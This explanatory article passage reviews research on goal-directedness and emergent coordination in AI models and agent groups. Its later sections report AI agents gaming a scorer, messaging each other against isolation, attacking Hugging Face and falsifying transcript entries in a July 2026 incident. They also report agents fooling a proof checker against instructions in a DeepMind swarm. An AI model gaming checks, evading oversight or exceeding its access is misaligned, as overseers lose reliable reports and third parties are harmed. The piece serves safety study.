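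Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have repeated the evaluation on models released in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish agency by every standard. A short program that measures each block fifty times and stacks the two tallest would score about 1, but it would still stack the two tallest if somebody started rewarding short towers.

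### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. It chose a best move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the goal rather than to a familiar layout.

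Keys distracted the model when it didn't need them. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. An observer who assumed that its behaviour was directed only at the goal square would therefore miss part of what drove it.

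They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes located the model and the goal only roughly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of purpose. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to any square outside its row and column.

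A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced parts of its activity with activity recorded when the goal or the model was at a different position on the grid. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They regard the causal link between the internal map and the model's behaviour as unproven.

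### Synergy in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied where in a model the parts carry information jointly. They did not look for goals. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and most of the parts they studied were attention heads, which gather information from earlier in the text. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, the parts were "experts", sub-networks that each handle some of the work.

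They gave the models prompts ranging from grammar correction to comforting a friend. As a model wrote 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), they recorded the size of each head's output at every token. They then applied a version of partial information decomposition to every pair of heads, counting only synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest by average synergy and by average redundancy, then subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. For example, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy gets 70.

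High-scoring heads were concentrated in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. This pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models, and resembles one found earlier in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and formed gradually as the model learned. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern, since the model's architecture stayed the same throughout.

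It is less clear that the scores measure integration. The redundancy rule that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use would also assign synergy to two unrelated lamps, so heads that follow separate rhythms could score highly. Shifting the heads' records in time relative to one another, as Riedl did with his groups of agents, would help show how much of the synergy depends on coordination. The scores also use the size of each head's output and ignore its content. As Riedl and Rosas note, the study covers only synergy between pairs.

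Switching off heads gives stronger evidence that those with high synergy scores matter. When the researchers switched off heads in order of score, starting with the most synergistic, the models' predictions changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. They also added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell substantially more than when they added noise to random heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads.

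In a third experiment, they trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half led to higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g, a standardised effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. Each group had five runs, and a modest gain in accuracy could produce a g of 5.0 if the results within each group were close together. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

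These experiments support the claim that the high-scoring heads are important, but do not yet show that synergy is the reason. Most of those heads are in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons. Comparing them with less synergistic heads from the same layers would help separate the two explanations. Other researchers have removed whole middle layers with little loss in performance. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to tests that were too simple to need integration.

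### Swapping the goal

A model could integrate information thoroughly without pursuing a goal, as the parity lamps do, and it could use all its ability on a task without having a causal level of its own. A goal-swap experiment could test one model for both goal pursuit and a causal level of its own. While the model builds the tallest tower it can, experimenters would read its current goal, "tall" or "short", from its internal activity, using a rule chosen in advance. They could then use the criteria that Riedl and Rosas describe to test whether this goal variable carries information about the model's future that no single head carries.

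The next step is to change the internal activity in several different ways, each of which sets the goal variable to "short", without changing the prompt. If the goal is a cause at its own level, the model should start choosing short blocks after every such change, and should choose different blocks if the blocks' heights change. If some of the changes make it build short towers and others make it stop building, the goal variable, like total cholesterol, lumps together states with different effects.

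The researchers could also recalculate GD after removing the most synergistic heads, and compare the result with removing equally many other heads from the same layers. In the three-block example, suppose a model could average 17.6 cm and did so. If removing the synergistic heads lowered both its ability and its actual result to 16.8 cm, GD would still be 1, and those heads would have contributed to the model's ability. If it could still average 17.6 cm but averaged only 16.8 cm, GD would fall to 0.5, and the heads would have helped it apply its ability to the goal.

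The eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested aren't suitable, because outsiders can't edit their internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B is suitable, and Arghal and colleagues have already built probes for it. However, their single-layer edits failed, which suggests that changing the model's goal by editing its internal activity would take some work.

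## What has been measured in groups of AI agents

Groups of agents are easier to observe than the attention heads inside a model, because anyone can read each agent's guesses or messages. Riedl used the guesses from the game whose statistics appear earlier to study when ten language-model agents form an integrated group rather than just a collection of individuals.

### Guessing a number without talking

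Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many others are playing. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose the target is 253. If all ten say 25, their total of 250 is too low. If they all then say 26, their total of 260 is too high, and they can go back and forth forever. They would win if seven said 25 and three said 26, but nobody tells them who should say which. Robert Goldstone and colleagues, who designed the game, found that groups of people solve it reliably by settling into different roles.

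In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each extra group member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its choice of words more random, raised the odds by about 50%. This makes sense because randomness can lead identical copies to act differently.

The main experiment used groups of ten at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

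- **Plain:** the agents get the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Personas:** each agent also gets a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who loves classical music.
- **Personas and instruction:** each agent with a persona is also told to think about what the others might guess and to adjust its own guess to complement the group.

Besides shuffling the records, Riedl compared some results with simulated agents that follow the midpoint rule mechanically. Groups of these agents win only when the target is divisible by the number of players.

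### Signs of emergence

The macro variable was the group's error, the total of the guesses minus the target. Ψ compares how well this error predicts its own later value with how well the agents, taken separately, predict it. After correction for chance, the typical Ψ was above zero in all three conditions.

The evidence comes from many small effects. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance alone. Only about 3.5% of single groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value for all the groups was below 10⁻¹⁶, which can happen if many groups score slightly above their shuffled records and very few score far above them. The result is therefore evidence about these groups in general, but provides very little evidence about any particular group.

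Synergy between pairs of agents was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of groups with personas and only 18% of groups with the added instruction. The instruction had its clearest effect on a different measure, which Riedl calls total stability. For each of the 120 possible sets of three agents in a group, he calculated how much information their present guesses jointly give about the next error. He then divided the median by the entropy of the error. Total stability was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions, but clearly positive with the instruction (p = 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴).

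However, the third agent in each set added almost no information beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl concludes that the agents had mostly aligned themselves with the shared feedback, which makes the group stable but its information redundant. Agents in the instructed groups also differed from one another most consistently. For example, some kept guessing higher than others. It didn't matter which personas they had or how diverse these were.

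The three conditions had similar success rates. Riedl tested whether synergy helps groups win using only the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop structure. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (0.24, p = 0.014). Each increased the other's effect on the odds of success by about 27%. This fits the game, since the agents must agree on which way to move the total without all moving by the same amount. But a p-value of 0.014 is modest evidence in a study with so many tests. A separate analysis of whether the instruction improved success by increasing synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

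Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table shows how often the groups won:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The instruction didn't reliably help, and three of the four models did somewhat worse with it than with personas alone. The measure based on sets of three agents was significant for every model except Qwen3. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck when they were told that 8 was too low and 9 was too high. They kept rereading the rules instead of concluding that the other agents had changed their guesses, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were reconsidering more than once.

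### Other explanations

All ten agents receive the same feedback, so their guesses may rise and fall together even if none of them takes the others into account. Shuffling the rounds disrupts this shared movement as well as any real coordination, so a score above the shuffled one could come from either.

The mechanical agents are a better comparison because they also respond to the feedback. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and used these agents as the baseline, only the instructed groups still showed significant synergy between pairs (p = 0.025). When he instead removed a straight-line trend over time, the instructed groups were the only ones without significant synergy (p = 0.991). He attributes the second result to having too little data per category, which is plausible, but the finding is fragile because it reverses when the baseline changes. A more direct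 check would be to give the agents feedback recorded from another group. They would all still receive the same feedback, but none of them could influence it, so any remaining structure could not come from agents adjusting to one another.

The agents in each group are also copies of one model, so they might reach the same view of the game independently. Riedl compares the outcome to a Schelling point, a solution that people choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Testing groups that mix several models would help separate the effects of shared training from those of adjustment during the game.

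The instruction in the prompt tells agents to complement the group, so their complementary behaviour may partly show that GPT-4.1 follows instructions. No group received the instruction without personas, so we don't know whether it would work by itself. These limits matter little to an engineer who just wants a prompt that makes a group more stable, but they matter if we want to know how readily such groups form on their own.

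Finally, the macro variable is a sum, and a sum can look emergent even when its parts are unrelated, as the number of lit lamps did. For the corrected scores, Riedl shuffled the record in blocks of two rounds, in the same order for all agents. This also destroys most of the pattern in each agent's own guesses over time, so ten unrelated agents that changed their guesses slowly could score above their shuffled records. Removing straight-line trends first helps, but it can leave other slow changes in place.

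### Coordination and a goal for the group

Even if further experiments removed all these doubts, a predictable error wouldn't show that the group has a goal. A group that alternated between five rounds too low and five rounds too high would have a fairly predictable error but would never win. The instructions also gave every agent the goal of reaching the target, so we can't tell from a win whether the group has a goal of its own.

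A stricter standard, from the collective agency framework, is whether a model with one agent predicts what the group does. A single player who controlled all ten numbers could choose any total from 0 to 500, and would find the target within nine rounds by always trying the midpoint of the remaining range. Only about 23% of the GPT-4.1 groups finished that quickly, so a model with one competent player would predict most groups badly.

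A model of a clumsier player might fit the group's behaviour better. Researchers could test this by changing the target halfway through a game, or replacing one agent with a program that always outputs 50, and checking whether the model predicts how the group responds. Riedl's results support the claim that a prompt can change how closely coordinated a group's behaviour is. This is narrower than the claim that a group is better than one player, which he didn't set out to show.

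### The July 2026 incident

A much larger group formed in July 2026 without anybody planning it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

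Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were quite well organised. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. The group also had conventions for reserving shared resources and vetoing plans. Once, when the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The conventions didn't always work. For example, one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead.

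This looks more like the mountain rescue team than the people walking down the same street. But the formal tests need more than a resemblance:

| Test | Evidence from July | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The message board kept information while agents came and went | A rule for who belonged, such as everyone who posted or only those who attacked |
| Adaptation | Hundreds of agents switched projects within hours when a new opportunity appeared | Repeated runs in which someone changes what the agents' actions achieve |
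| Goal prediction | "Get past the scorer" accounts for most of the large projects | A comparison with predictions from each agent's own goal |
| Synergy | The group reached milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached | A macro variable and enough data to estimate probabilities |
| One-agent model | Agents divided up work and followed some common rules | Interventions on the group, such as removing its coordinators |

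The group's main activity is consistent with either one shared goal or 1,200 similar individual ones. An agent that cared only about its own score would also try to fool the scorer and swap tips with others. Better evidence for a group goal is that some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. However, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one agent was told in a message that it had no score to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own version because of the risk to its task. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, so helpful individuals could have produced the same pattern without a group goal.

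Many of the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers but wrongly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. This suggests a sharper test. If someone had corrected this belief, a group aiming for passing scores should have submitted the answers and dropped its other projects, including the attack. Researchers would now struggle to run this experiment because OpenAI has deactivated the research model that made up about 95% of the agents involved.

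In something like an accidental experiment, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped early on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The group may have depended on its coordinators, but activity could also have fallen because many other agents stopped at the same time, or because the attack had found little that helped with the scorer.

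The records are also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and it had to reconstruct the timing of individual actions. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the large volume of material, and warn that these agents may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was.

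The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. The July incident supports this claim whether or not the group was an agent. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes a June incident in which agents also found one another. These agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, left 18,000 posts on a German wiki and pooled their answers to a web-search task.

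### A hundred agents proving theorems

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to tbreak, they ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same weights and core prompts, but randomly varied mathematical personas. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements, from easy exercises to open problems. They could work together through official channels by posting on a public board, sending private messages, and reading a library of every proof the automatic checker accepted.

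The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a way to fool the checker. Its false proofs went into the library, where others found and copied the trick, and 27 minutes later the checker had accepted proofs of all 34 remaining problems. Clark lists the four roles that the researchers identified:

| Role | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | used the trick although their instructions forbade cheating |
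| Converts | 5% | hesitated, then cheated under competitive pressure |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | refused to cheat, and warned others, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | never noticed the trick and kept working on real proofs |

Nobody assigned these roles. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour also appeared in independent runs, so it wasn't a one-off. The agents shared the same weights, so their differences must have come from their personas, chance, or what each agent saw and when. Giving the same personas to new agents and comparing their roles would help separate these explanations.

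The agents had different roles but, unlike the members of the rescue team, they didn't become a team. The whistleblowers and exploiters worked against each other. The extracts quoted by skybrian in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* show that most of the unaware solvers' effort was wasted. When they finished reasoning, they found no problems left, and either kept checking for new ones or quit.

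How purposeful the group looks depends on which macro variable is used. The number of accepted proofs rose from 37 to 71, as if the group had been pursuing that number and had reached it, but the number of genuine solutions stayed at 37. Neither number measures the whistleblowers' attempts to expose the false proofs. They could expose them because the library that spread the trick also made it visible, but they could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it.

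In July, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began soon joined the attack. Only 14 of DeepMind's 100 agents cheated, or 37% of the 38 that knew about the trick. The rates may differ because the July agents were looking for a method that would help all of them, while DeepMind's agents were competing to be the first to submit a proof and get credit for each problem. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so this is only a guess. DeepMind could test it by rerunning the same 100 agents and crediting all of them for every problem that any of them solved.
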